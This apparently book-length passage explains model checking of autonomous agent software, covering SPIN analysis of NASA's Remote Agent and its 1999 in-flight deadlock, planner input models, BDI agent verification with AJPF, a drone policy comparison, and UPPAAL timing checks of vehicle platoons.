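The user can also choose an abstraction by hand. Clarke and colleagues derive the abstract model directly from the program text, so they never build the full model. For arithmetic, they replace numbers with their remainders after division by a chosen integer. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the inputs, so the abstract model can compute it without the original numbers. They used this method to verify a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, although BDDs alone work poorly for multipliers.

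By contrast, a pass allows no conclusion about the system if the model omits some of the system's behaviour. Suppose that copying fails when the disk is full and the agent goes on to "ready without a backup" anyway. If the modeller forgets this transition, the model is the same as before and the specification holds, but the real agent deletes files that have no backup. The model is not an over-approximation because it lacks one of the system's runs. A counterexample from such a model would still be real, provided that the transitions it does contain are correct.

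The same distinction applies when a nondeterministic choice replaces a language model. If the finite model allows every available action at every step, it over-approximates the language model's behavior, because the language model's actual choice is always among those actions. The 10^5000 possible inputs then reduce to a few branches, and a pass holds for any language model in that position, as long as the list of actions is complete and their effects are modeled correctly. If the finite model includes only the actions its designer expects, a pass may not hold for a language model that takes other actions.

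## NASA's Remote Agent checked with SPIN

In May 1999 NASA gave an AI program called the Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals, and it worked out on board which actions would achieve them and when. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the program with SPIN and found several errors, but during the flight a different part deadlocked within a day.

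The architecture, which Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) describe in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, has three main components:

- The planner turns goals into a plan, which is a flexible schedule of activities that may overlap.
- The executive carries out the plan. It breaks activities down into commands, monitors progress and tries another method if one fails.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis component, infers the condition of the hardware from commands and sensor data, and recommends repairs.

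Many things happen on a spacecraft at once. While the camera takes a picture, for example, the attitude controller has to hold the craft still and the main engine has to be off. The executive therefore runs many tasks concurrently. Its programmers wrote it in a multithreaded version of Lisp, extended with a set of macros called the Executive Sequencing Language.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes the executive as having three layers. The bottom layer, core services, works like an operating system for tasks. The middle layer contains engine modules, such as the one that runs plans, and the top layer contains programs specific to the mission. In April and May 1997, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix modelled a subset of the core services. They did not model the executive's upper layers, the planner or Livingstone,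 so the check covered the management of concurrent tasks but none of the planning or diagnosis that made the Remote Agent an AI system.

### From Lisp to Promela

A task often needs conditions to hold while it runs. For example, one task may need the camera on while another needs it off. To prevent such conflicts, a task must lock a condition in a shared lock table before trying to bring it about.

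A condition can also fail later, while tasks still depend on it. The executive keeps a database of the conditions that currently hold. A background task, the daemon, sleeps until this database or the lock table changes, then compares the two. If a locked condition no longer holds, the tasks that rely on it have to stop.

The researchers translated this code by hand from about 3,000 lines of Lisp into 500 lines of Promela, SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and limited the model to a small number of tasks and conditions. The translation was slow because Lisp is much more expressive than Promela. Abstraction and translation took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and verification took about one week.

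They then stated two properties, with suggestions from the Remote Agent's programmers:

- **Release.** A task releases all its locks before it ends. The researchers put an assertion at the end of each task in the Promela code, so this is a safety property.
- **Abort.** If a locked condition breaks, all tasks that rely on it eventually stop, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them. In LTL this has the form G(broken → F stopped), which is a liveness property.

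SPIN exhaustively searched the different versions of the model, which had between 3,000 and 200,000 states. No search took more than about 20 seconds or 7 megabytes of memory.

The checks revealed five errors. One violated the release property and three violated the abort property. The fifth only made the program execute some code twice, so the paper's claim in its abstract of five concurrency errors is a slight overstatement.

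The release error arose in the clean-up routine that was meant to release a task's locks if the daemon interrupted the task. The routine itself was not protected from interruption. If a condition broke just as a task was about to release its lock, the daemon could interrupt the task before it did so, and the task ended with the lock still in the table.

All the errors SPIN found were also present in the Lisp program. SPIN could have missed other errors in the program, because nobody had shown that the model was an over-approximation of it, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction may have removed some. They also chose what to leave out of the model before they stated the two properties, so they could not tailor the model to those properties.

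### The missed signal

One of the three abort errors later turned out to be the important one. In simplified Promela, the daemon's loop looks like this:

```
do
:: check_locks();
   if
   :: events == seen -> wait_for_event()
   :: else -> seen = events
   fi
od
```

The variable "events" counts all changes to the lock table and the database, and "seen" is the daemon's copy of that count. The programmers had realised that a change might occur while the daemon was checking. The daemon therefore compares the two numbers before it goes to sleep. If they differ, it updates its copy and checks again.

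This leaves a gap between the comparison and the wait. Suppose both counts are 4:

| Step | Daemon | Other software | events | seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the locks and finds no problem | | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | compares the counts, which are equal | | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (interrupted) | a locked condition breaks, and a signal goes out | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | starts to wait | | 5 | 4 |

A signal wakes only tasks that are already waiting. In step 3 the daemon is not yet waiting, so the signal has no effect. The counts now differ, but the daemon will not compare them again until another signal wakes it. If no further change occurs, it sleeps forever and the tasks continue without the condition they depend on.

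The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another task. Step 3 can then happen only before the comparison, which would detect it, or after the daemon has started to wait, when the signal would wake it.

SPIN could find the error because Promela lets another process run between a comparison and the statement after the arrow. As with Pnueli's assignment, modeling the two as one indivisible step would have hidden the error.

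### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent's own team relied on testing. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that the most realistic testbeds were scarce and ran no faster than real time, so that one of them allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran most tests on simpler simulators. It reports that it found and fixed over 800 bugs there in six months. (Havelund and colleagues give a much lower figure, 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months.)

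The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. Around 7 a.m. the next day, the operators noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped executing the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy. They used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to gather information, and then ended the experiment. By then it had achieved about 70 per cent of its objectives.

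By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section in the plan execution code. Two tasks took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other:

1. The first task compares its copy of an event count with the current count. They are equal, so it is about to wait for the second task's signal.
2. Before it starts to wait, the second task sends that signal, which is lost.
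3. The first task starts to wait.
4. The second task waits for the first task's reply, which the first task would send only after waking up.

The flight code had the same error as the daemon, but with a worse outcome. Any later change to the database would have woken the daemon, but in the flight code the only task that could wake the first task was itself waiting for the first task, so the two deadlocked.

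The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of such races on the ground, nor in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed. Havelund and colleagues attribute this to the scheduler, which testers do not control and whose timing varies with the operating system and whatever else is running. Repeated passes on the ground therefore do not show how likely the fault is in space.

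The team wrote a patch for the deadlock, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft. They thought the patch had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur, because it had never appeared on the testbeds. The team prepared a contingency procedure in case it did. The deadlock did not return, and a new six-hour scenario on Friday achieved the remaining objectives.

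### The weekend experiment

On that same Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the verification group at Ames the executive's source code and challenged it to find the error. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* gives the subsystem's size as 10,000 lines of Lisp. The group had not spoken to the debugging team, but it knew that the failure involved messages exchanged between a planner process and an executive process. It set itself a deadline of Monday, when the debugging team would return from mission control.

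Half the group read the code and by Saturday afternoon had extracted about 700 suspicious lines. They explained the structure of these lines to the other half, but not where they suspected the error. The other half spent most of their time understanding the code, then wrote an abstract version in Java. The group had recently built Java PathFinder, which translates Java to Promela, so SPIN could check the Java version without another translation by hand. On Sunday morning SPIN found a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

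Havelund and colleagues call this a clean-room experiment, and the result is impressive for a weekend, but people reading the code deserve much of the credit. Members of both halves of the group noticed that the code resembled the daemon's loop from 1997, which according to the paper greatly helped to narrow the search. SPIN then produced a run that demonstrated the error they suspected. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can quickly settle a precise question about a few hundred lines of code, but much weaker evidence that the group would have found an unfamiliar error in 10,000 lines. The debugging team had diagnosed the error faster, in less than a day, from the spacecraft's own data.

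### Coverage and cost

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had checked the faulty code before the flight. The 1997 work was meant to evaluate the technology, so the group had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The Remote Agent's programmers also wrote the faulty code only after that work had ended, so even a complete check of the 1997 executive would have missed the deadlock. To find it, someone would have had to repeat the check as the software changed.

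This was hardly practical in 1997. Lowry estimates that one person could then analyse about 30 lines of source code a day, so a subsystem of 10,000 lines would take 333 working days, well over a year. His estimate for 2002 is 1,000 lines a day, which would reduce the same job to ten days. Both figures are for his own group's tools, and the improvement applies to Java programs rather than Lisp.

Part of the saving came from automatic abstraction. In the weekend's Java model, the event counter wrapped around after three events to keep the number of states small. Nobody had proved this harmless, and three new events in a row would look like none. The deadlock does not depend on the wrap-around, because it needs only one lost signal. A later tool removed the counters and recorded only facts about them, such as whether a task's copy equals the current count. If the two are equal and an event occurs,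 they become unequal. If they were already unequal, they may or may not match after the event, so the abstract program allows both possibilities unless another recorded fact rules one out. The tool used an automatic prover to compute these updates, which over-approximate the original program's behavior. The user still has to choose which facts to record, and a poor choice leaves the abstraction too coarse to prove anything.

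The developers agreed that testing would not have caught the errors found in 1997. The evidence for this is unusually strong for the missed signal, because an error of the same form went undetected in all the ground tests and then stopped the agent in flight. Nobody ran a comparison for the other errors, so the claim rests only on the developers' judgement there.

The flight also suggests an easier way to use a counterexample. After SPIN exposed the pattern in 1997, an engineer could have searched all new code, without building a model, for places where a task compares a count and then waits. Instead, people recognised the pattern only after the deadlock.

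### A planner's input model in Promela

The Remote Agent's planner still had to be tested, because Nayak and colleagues considered it impossible to generate every plan it might produce. Late in the project, they picked out 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 test cases around them. These tests revealed two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5 per cent of all possible starting times.

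Havelund, Groce and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later took up this problem in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. They worked with Aspen, a planner that was commanding the Earth Observer 1 satellite. Its input model describes the available activities, the resources they need and the order in which they may occur. Aspen searches heuristically for one good plan. An engineer who inspects a hundred of its plans by hand cannot tell whether the input model also permits a dangerous one.

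The group wrote MAP, a program that translates such input models into Promela. Each activity becomes a process with two indivisible steps, its beginning and its end. A process can take a step only if the necessary resources are available and the ordering constraints allow it. Every successful run of these processes corresponds to a plan. To look for a certain kind of plan, the user has SPIN check the claim that no run produces one. Any counterexample SPIN finds is such a plan.

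A small example concerns a planetary rover that drills, charges its battery and transmits its results:

- The group first asked for any plan that ends with a transmission. SPIN returned one in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled, because the input model did not require the data buffer to be full.
- After they had corrected this, SPIN found no plan at all. The battery started with 75 units and could gain 25, while drilling took 70 and transmission 30. This left nothing, although the input model required a reserve of 10.
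- With 10 more units, SPIN found a sensible plan. The group then asked for a plan that transmits without drilling first, and SPIN found none.

The meaning of a "no errors" report from SPIN depends on whether the user has described a plan that should exist or one that should not. SPIN reported "no errors" in the second check, which revealed a fault in the input model, and again in the final check, where it was the desired result.

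The real-world case used the input model for Earth Observer 1, which described more than 100 activities in about 7,300 lines. MAP translated it into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The satellite has two imaging instruments that share a recorder, and the designers worried that one activity might write to it while another was reading or writing. SPIN found no such conflict. A first search covered 10 million states in under 12 minutes on one processor. A second covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days on one processor and in eight hours on eight.

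Both searches used bitstate hashing, and neither was complete. The paper describes verifying the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but it doesn't estimate what share of the reachable states SPIN visited. Without that estimate, the figure of 2.5 billion is little help in judging how many states remained unchecked.

MAP's translation ignores durations and other time values, real numbers and priorities, and users must rewrite by hand any C++ functions that the input model calls. Leaving out durations should be harmless for a conflict over the recorder, because it only adds orderings that real timing would exclude. But Havelund, Groce and colleagues do not prove that the translation as a whole preserves every plan. The check also does not cover Aspen's search procedure or the software that executes its plans.

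## Agent programs that act on beliefs and goals

The hand translation of the Remote Agent's executive was slow and did not cover code written later. A model checker that worked directly on the agent's own program could repeat the check after every change. Researchers at Liverpool, Durham and NASA Ames pursued this idea for belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, whose structure is unusually close to that of a finite model.

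A BDI program stores the reasons for its actions in explicit data structures:

- Beliefs are facts about the agent and its surroundings. They may be incomplete or wrong.
- Desires, or goals, are conditions that the agent should bring about.
- Intentions are goals for which the agent has already selected a plan.
- Plans are rules, written by the programmer, for reacting to new beliefs and goals.

To say that such an agent "believes" something means only that the fact is in its list of beliefs or follows from that list.

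The following plan is in AgentSpeak, a BDI language. It comes from an example by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, in which a robot r1 searches a grid for garbage and carries it to a second robot, r2, at an incinerator:

```
+garbage(r1) : checking(slots)
    <- !stop(check);
       !take(garb, r2);
       !continue(check).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here a new belief that there is garbage at r1's position. The part after it is a condition that limits the plan to times when r1 believes it is searching. The remaining lines set goals to interrupt the search, take the garbage to r2 and resume the search, in that order.

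An interpreter runs the program by repeating a cycle:

1. It reads incoming messages and sensor data and updates the beliefs. Each change creates an event.
2. It takes the oldest event and looks for the first plan whose trigger matches and whose condition holds.
3. It adds this plan to the intentions.
4. It picks an intention and executes the next step of its plan, which may be an action, a change of belief or a new goal.

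The agent's state consists of its beliefs, events, intentions and messages, and its reasoning cycle determines the transitions between states. If these lists have a maximum length and their entries come from a finite set, the agent has finitely many states. A tool can derive the agent's model from the program, so a person only has to describe the environment.

### From translation to execution

Bordini and colleagues first wrote a translator from a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Promela. SPIN needs finite data structures, so the user limits the number of beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages. If an agent exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and the check stops, so a limit that is too low cannot cause the check to miss behaviour without the user knowing.

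Checking the cleaning robots revealed mistakes in the program and in a specification. An earlier version of the plan above lacked the condition "checking(slots)", so the robot reacted to any garbage it passed while carrying a piece to the incinerator. The faulty specification required that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its position, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. This fails if r1 delivers the last piece and r2 burns it before r1 updates its beliefs, because r1 still briefly believes there is garbage at its own position, but no more will arrive at r2's.

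The group also translated AgentSpeak into Java and checked the result with a newer version of Java PathFinder (JPF), which runs compiled Java programs directly instead of translating them into Promela. Translating into Java was simpler and made most of the limits unnecessary, but the checks were much slower. For one property, with two pieces of garbage placed at random on a five-by-five grid, SPIN explored 333,413 states in 66 seconds. JPF explored only 236,946 states but took almost 19 hours, about a thousand times as long. Bordini and colleagues note that they used an old version of JPF.

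Each new BDI language would have needed its own translator. In *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues (2008) replaced the translators with a shared Java library for building interpreters and an extended checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the interpreter, which runs the agent program. Wherever the run could continue in several ways, for example because a sensor may or may not report something, AJPF saves the current state, follows one option, and later backtracks to try the others.

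AJPF records a state only after a complete reasoning cycle, to keep the number of states down. The earlier Promela version had four separate steps per cycle and let other agents act between them. The coarser steps save time but exclude interference between agents within a cycle.

AJPF works best with interpreters built from its own library, but developers usually run their agents on a language's standard interpreter, which is often faster and more up to date. Using the program as its own model therefore gives a result that carries over only if both interpreters treat the program in the same way. The Remote Agent's translators had to establish that their model matched the original for every piece of code, but here it is enough to establish once per language that the interpreters match.

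### Exporting the explored states

AJPF is slow mainly because it executes a large amount of Java code for every transition. As it runs, it also builds a much simpler Kripke structure, in which each state is a number with a list of the relevant facts that hold there. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster save this structure and pass it to SPIN or to Prism, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

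The test of the SPIN export used an agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies. At each action, any combination of messages might arrive. The first property was that the agent never believes something bad has happened. Each later property added another premise, such as "if the agent has told satellite 1 its position, it will eventually believe that satellite 1 is there".

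| Property | AJPF alone | Building the model for export | SPIN | Export and SPIN together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s | 5 min 19 s |
| 2 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 50 s | 3 s | 5 min 53 s |
| 3 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s | 6 min 32 s |
| 4 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 34 s | 6 s | 7 min 40 s |
| 5 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s | 8 min 37 s |
| 6 | failed | 8 min 51 s | 22 s | 9 min 13 s |

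The export saves little time for a single property. It saves more when the model is built once, with all the facts that any of the properties mention, and then reused. All six checks would then take roughly 8 minutes 51 seconds plus 48 seconds for SPIN, while AJPF alone needed almost 37 minutes for the first five. On the sixth, AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for the formula.

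The experiment measures only speed. If the first property holds, the other five follow logically, so their premises only make the check harder. The paper reports times but no state counts. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports between 1,381 and 3,333 states for a similar satellite leader, depending on the property. SPIN could search a model of that size almost instantly, which suggests most of its time went into translating and compiling the formula. The later journal version, *Two-stage agent program verification* (2018), claims only that the export "potentially" improves efficiency.

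The export to Prism makes it possible to check properties that AJPF cannot express. The test case was a program that steers an unmanned aircraft, with a radar that notices a potential collision 90 per cent of the time. Prism calculated the probability of

G(collision → F evade)

as 90 per cent. Here "collision" means that a potential collision is perceptible, and "evade" means that the agent's last action was an evasive manoeuvre.

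The exported model has only 14 states, so one can follow it by hand and see that the formula is too weak. After a successful manoeuvre, a second potential collision arises. The agent's last action is still the first manoeuvre, so the formula counts the second collision as evaded whether or not the radar notices it. The e-mail agent's stale approval was the same problem. The model contains no second manoeuvre, perhaps only because the simulated flight ends there.

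In a larger version with air traffic control, the probability fell to 30 per cent, because the aircraft might instead land or change its heading on instruction.

### Checking decisions instead of outcomes

A model checker that runs the agent's program still needs some description of the world in which the agent acts. For a vehicle, the obvious safety property is

G ¬collision,

"the vehicle never collides". To check it, one would have to model the brakes, the road and the other drivers. Dennis and colleagues propose checking a property of the agent's decisions instead. With B for "the agent believes" and A for "the agent's last action was", an example is

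G(B collision_near → F A avoid),

"if the agent believes a collision is near, it chooses to avoid it". In their general scheme, G ¬bad becomes G B ¬bad.

They argue that the crucial point in verifying such a system is that the agent "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". The agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, and the question is whether it would make the same decision as that person, given the same information. They also object that a detailed model of the world contains many assumptions deep in its code that users of the result may never see.

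The check makes very few assumptions about the world. In the systems the researchers study, a separate layer of software turns sensor readings into beliefs, e.g. a falling fuel pressure into "thruster x is broken". They examine this layer to list the beliefs it can produce. Whenever the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of these beliefs, including some that are very unlikely to occur. If the list is complete, these combinations over-approximate what the sensors can report.

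One of their examples is a car with adaptive cruise control. The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit, and it can receive four beliefs:

- The distance to the car in front is safe.
- The car is at the speed limit.
- The driver is pressing the accelerator.
- The driver is pressing the brake.

This gives 16 combinations, and AJPF also considers those in which the driver presses both pedals at once. The property is

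G(A accelerate → B safe),

AJPF confirmed that "whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the distance is safe". The property holds because the program has only two plans that accelerate, and both require a safe distance. One plan is for reaching the speed limit and also requires that the driver is pressing neither pedal. The other responds to the accelerator pedal.

A second version of the agent can change lanes and follows the British rule of keeping left except to overtake. Its seven input beliefs can combine in 128 ways, and it has many more plans than the first version, so reading the program can no longer reliably replace model checking. AJPF confirmed that the agent changes lanes only when it believes it is safe to do so.

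The satellite programs were a harder test, because their developers had not written them for verification and had already tested them in simulation and on hardware. Model checking still found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. For instance, the agent might receive a report of another broken thruster after it had already abandoned a manoeuvre. The developers added plans for these cases.

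The state count and running time of these checks rose sharply when thrusters could fail. Checking a property of one satellite took 33 states and 10 seconds if no thruster could fail. A similar property took 16,609 states and 1 hour 19 minutes if any of three thrusters could fail. For a stronger property, the researchers let only one thruster fail because the automaton would otherwise have become too large.

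### When the belief is false

Suppose the radar misses a stationary lorry. The cruise-control agent believes that the distance is safe, accelerates and hits the lorry. The property still holds, because the agent acted on its belief. A critic can fairly object that the people in the car only care whether it hits the lorry.

Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees concern decisions, not external effects. They reply that engineers should verify sensors and control systems by methods suited to them, and then combine the results by logical deduction. Their example is a rescue robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. AJPF establishes that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The researchers then add three assumptions:

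- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when there is one in its square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

The robot therefore finds the person. If it never believed it saw anyone, it would visit every square, including the person's, where the sensor would report the person, which is a contradiction. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the argument. Because the assumptions are explicit, readers can see that the conclusion fails if the person crawls from square to square.

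For the car, the corresponding assumption is that "safe" is calculated correctly. Here the researchers rely on a proof by Loos and colleagues, who used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a certain distance rules out collisions. The car behind may accelerate at rate A for a reaction time ε before it brakes at rate b. If its initial speed is v, it travels

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

before it stops. The condition that Dennis and colleagues print lacks the term εv, which accounts for the car's existing speed during the reaction time. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, A = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared, the omission shortens the required distance by 22.5 metres. It may be no more than a misprint. However, AJPF would have returned the same verdict with either formula, because the agent receives only the word "safe" and not the calculation behind it.

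So the division of labour is sound, but most of the risk may lie in what the model checker does not cover. Few real sensors are right in every case, so an assumption such as "the robot believes it sees a person exactly when there is one" will usually be false. Dennis and colleagues expect this and suggest probabilistic statements instead, such as how often the agent avoids a bad state if its sensors are right 98 per cent of the time. The export to Prism was a first step towards this.

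The agent's side also has gaps. The researchers compiled the lists of possible beliefs by hand, and for the satellites they excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. The collision-avoidance property passes vacuously if no input or rule ever produces the belief "collision near". The method also requires beliefs that a checker can read, which a language-model agent does not have, at least inside the language model.

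### Five model checkers on one drone

AJPF's running times raise the question of how much speed depends on the choice of model checker. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers at KU Leuven on a drone that inspects electricity pylons. The drone chooses its actions using a policy stored as a large table, rather than a BDI program. The table lists which of 17 actions to execute for each of the 221,184 combinations of values of 16 variables, such as battery level and the state of the radio link. Dinh and Holvoet had already used the policy on a real drone.

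They checked four properties:

1. The drone lands only in predefined landing zones.
2. It never flies without permission.
3. It notifies the operator if the battery is low, the path is blocked, the radio link is degraded or obstacle detection has failed.
4. Under normal circumstances it eventually completes the inspection.

Like the Liverpool group, they did not build a detailed model of the environment. At first every variable may take any value at every step, so the drone might be on the ground at one step and in the air at the next without having taken off. The checker returns a counterexample of this kind, the user adds an assumption that excludes it, and the process repeats until the property holds. One assumption is that the drone changes location only while flying. Another is that if it keeps trying to take off, it will eventually be in the air.

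The operator can use the resulting list to see under what conditions the guarantee applies. But an assumption can make counterexamples disappear whether or not it is realistic. One assumption is that the radio link is never lost. The third property requires this, because a drone cannot notify anyone without a link, but the verification then doesn't cover how the drone behaves when its battery runs low out of radio contact. Contradictory assumptions would be worse, because no run would satisfy them and every property would pass. Dinh and Holvoet also assume that the drone always reads its variables correctly, so the objection about false beliefs applies here too.

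They allowed each tool 20 minutes per property. Because some tools could not handle the full policy, they also tried a small one with 64 combinations and six actions, to which the second property did not apply. The table gives the times for confirming the properties once all the necessary assumptions were in place:

| Tool | Method | Small policy, three properties | Full policy, four properties |
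|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | explicit states | 1.6 to 31 s | no result |
| SPIN | explicit states | 0.5 s for one, no result for two | no result |
| TLC | explicit states | 1.1 to 1.4 s | no result |
| Alloy | SAT solver, up to 50 steps | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1.0 to 4.0 s |
| NuSMV | binary decision diagrams | about 0.01 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |

Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures to state explosion in the three tools that list states one by one. That can't be the whole explanation, because SPIN had searched Remote Agent models with nearly as many states within seconds. The number of transitions probably explains the difference. If every variable can change freely, each of the 221,184 states can lead to any other, which makes about 49 billion transitions. At ten million transitions per second, a tool would need well over an hour to try them all. NuSMV doesn't need to list them, because it can represent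 them with a very short formula stating that any state can follow any other.

The small policy suggests that formula length is another cause. The policy has at most 4,096 transitions, yet SPIN could not confirm two of the three properties. In the SPIN checks, the assumptions were premises of the LTL formula. Because the computation needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length, a long list of assumptions can cause the tool to fail even on a tiny model. AJPF's failure on the sixth satellite property fits this explanation. So does TLC's better performance, because with TLC, Dinh and Holvoet had to build the assumptions into the model instead of the formula.

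It also helped that they used a standard algorithm from circuit design to compress the table into one short logical formula per action. In NuSMV they could then treat each action as an abbreviation for its formula, which removed 17 variables from the model.

Dinh and Holvoet conclude that both Alloy and NuSMV can verify the full policy. However, only NuSMV's passes are proofs, since nobody showed that Alloy's 50 steps are enough.

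The paper warns against generalising from one case, and this warning matters for BDI programs. The drone's next actions depend only on the current values of its variables, so a short formula can describe them. A BDI agent also carries unfinished plans from one cycle to the next. NuSMV can check such an agent only after another tool has worked out its states, and in the satellite experiment that step took nearly all of the total time.

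## Timed models of vehicle platoons and learned controllers in UPPAAL

The satellite and drone checks established what an agent does and in what order, but not how quickly. Timing matters on a motorway because a vehicle that eventually merges is of little use if another has to hold a gap open for ten minutes.

Adding a deadline also turns the liveness property "the vehicle eventually joins" into a safety property. Any run that reaches 91 seconds without a join refutes "the vehicle joins within 90 seconds". UPPAAL can check such properties because its models have clocks.

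### Joining and leaving a platoon

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver steers the front vehicle and the others follow it automatically, about five metres apart. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues checked the programs that decide when a vehicle may join or leave. Each vehicle's program is written in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language, and separate controllers handle speed and steering.

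A vehicle joins in the middle of the platoon as follows:

1. It asks the leader for a place in front of, say, vehicle X.
2. If the platoon is not yet at its maximum length, the leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres. X reports when it has done so.
3. The leader sends its agreement, and the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The joining vehicle's program switches on automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle in front.
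5. At less than 20 metres it switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells X to close the gap again, waits for X's report and confirms the join.

A vehicle that joins at the rear needs no gap. To leave, a vehicle requests permission from the leader, drops back to the maximum spacing, returns control of speed and steering to the driver, changes lane and reports that it has left.

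### Two tools for one system

For certification, Kamali and colleagues wanted to check the actual decision program instead of a model of it. AJPF can do this, but it has no clocks and is slow. Checking a single vehicle's program took around 12 hours, even with simple automata in place of everything around the vehicle, so checking the whole platoon was infeasible. UPPAAL is fast and handles time, but it cannot run a Gwendolen program or refer to the program's beliefs.

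They therefore split the check. For two vehicles, the whole system is

V₁ ∥ P₁ ∥ C ∥ P₂ ∥ V₂,

where P is a decision program, V is a vehicle with its controllers and surroundings, C is the communication between them, and ∥ means that the parts run side by side.

- AJPF checks each program P with untimed versions of V and C, in which a response may come at any time. These versions allow every real timing and more, so they are over-approximations, and the decision properties carry over to the whole system.
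- UPPAAL checks the timed V and C of all vehicles together. A small automaton replaces each program and keeps only the messages and commands it exchanges with the rest.

If both checks pass, the whole system has both sets of properties. The proof assumes that no property mixes beliefs with deadlines and that the programs take no time to reason.

The verification also assumes that the small automata match the programs. Kamali and colleagues wrote the automata by hand, described their untimed behaviour in temporal formulas and used AJPF to verify that the real program satisfied them. This check is complete only if the formulas exclude everything that the automata exclude. The Remote Agent's translators had no such check.

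One of the AJPF properties is that if a vehicle never believes it has the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lane. This is weaker than the actual requirement, which is that the vehicle must not change lane *before* it has the agreement. A run in which it changes lane first and receives the agreement later satisfies the weaker property. The weaker property is still enough here, as long as the vehicle keeps its goal of joining, because the untimed environment can also withhold the agreement forever. A program that changed lane too early would also do so on that run, and the property would fail.

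### An automaton with a clock

The part of the UPPAAL model that carries out a lane change has, in simplified form, two locations called "ready" and "changing", and a clock x:

- When the program commands a lane change, the automaton goes from ready to changing and resets x to zero.
- The location "changing" has the invariant x ≤ 25.
- The transition back to ready has the guard x ≥ 15 and reports that the vehicle has changed lane.

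The lane change therefore takes between 15 and 25 seconds, and UPPAAL represents all these durations with a zone. Without the invariant, the automaton could stay in "changing" forever and no deadline would hold.

Engineers estimated the 20 ± 5 seconds, as well as the 10 ± 5 seconds each for changing a gap and for approaching the vehicle in front. In the full model, a lane change can also fail. If it does, the leader stops waiting after a fixed time, has the gap closed, and can then handle the next request.

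A second clock measures the whole procedure. For a leader and three other vehicles, UPPAAL took less than three seconds to verify properties that include these:

- A vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after its neighbour has opened the gap.
- Whenever a vehicle completes a join, it has taken between 50 and 90 seconds.
- Whenever a vehicle completes its departure, it has taken between 30 and 50 seconds.

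The two time limits do not follow from the durations in the paper. A join consists of opening the gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, which takes between 5 + 15 + 5 + 5 = 30 and 15 + 25 + 15 + 15 = 70 seconds. With these durations, UPPAAL would have returned a 30-second join as a counterexample to the lower limit. Both intervals are exactly right if opening or closing a gap takes 20 ± 5 seconds instead of 10 ± 5, so the model probably used that value and the paper has a misprint.

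The formulas also say nothing about whether a join ever completes. A platoon that nobody could join would pass both time checks vacuously.

### Message delays and lane changes

In the UPPAAL model, the sender and receiver of a message take their transitions at the same instant, so messages take no time and are never lost. A join in the middle involves eight messages, each of which waits for an earlier step, so a delay of half a second per message would raise the upper limit from 90 to 94 seconds. If a message were lost, a program might wait for it indefinitely.

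The design has one procedure that keeps the platoon safe during a temporary delay and another that dissolves the platoon if the delay persists. The verified program omits both, because AJPF could no longer verify any property once they were included. The verification therefore does not cover these delays, when a platoon that depends on radio is most likely to become unsafe.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added a controller for lane changes. A vehicle first claims the space it wants to move into. If the claim overlaps with another vehicle's space, which includes its braking distance, the controller waits for a limited time and then gives up. With a leader and four vehicles, UPPAAL confirmed the same time limits and found no deadlock. It also confirmed that a vehicle can complete a join and a departure,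 so these results are not vacuous. The 12-hour AJPF check did not have to be repeated, because the decision program's structure had not changed.

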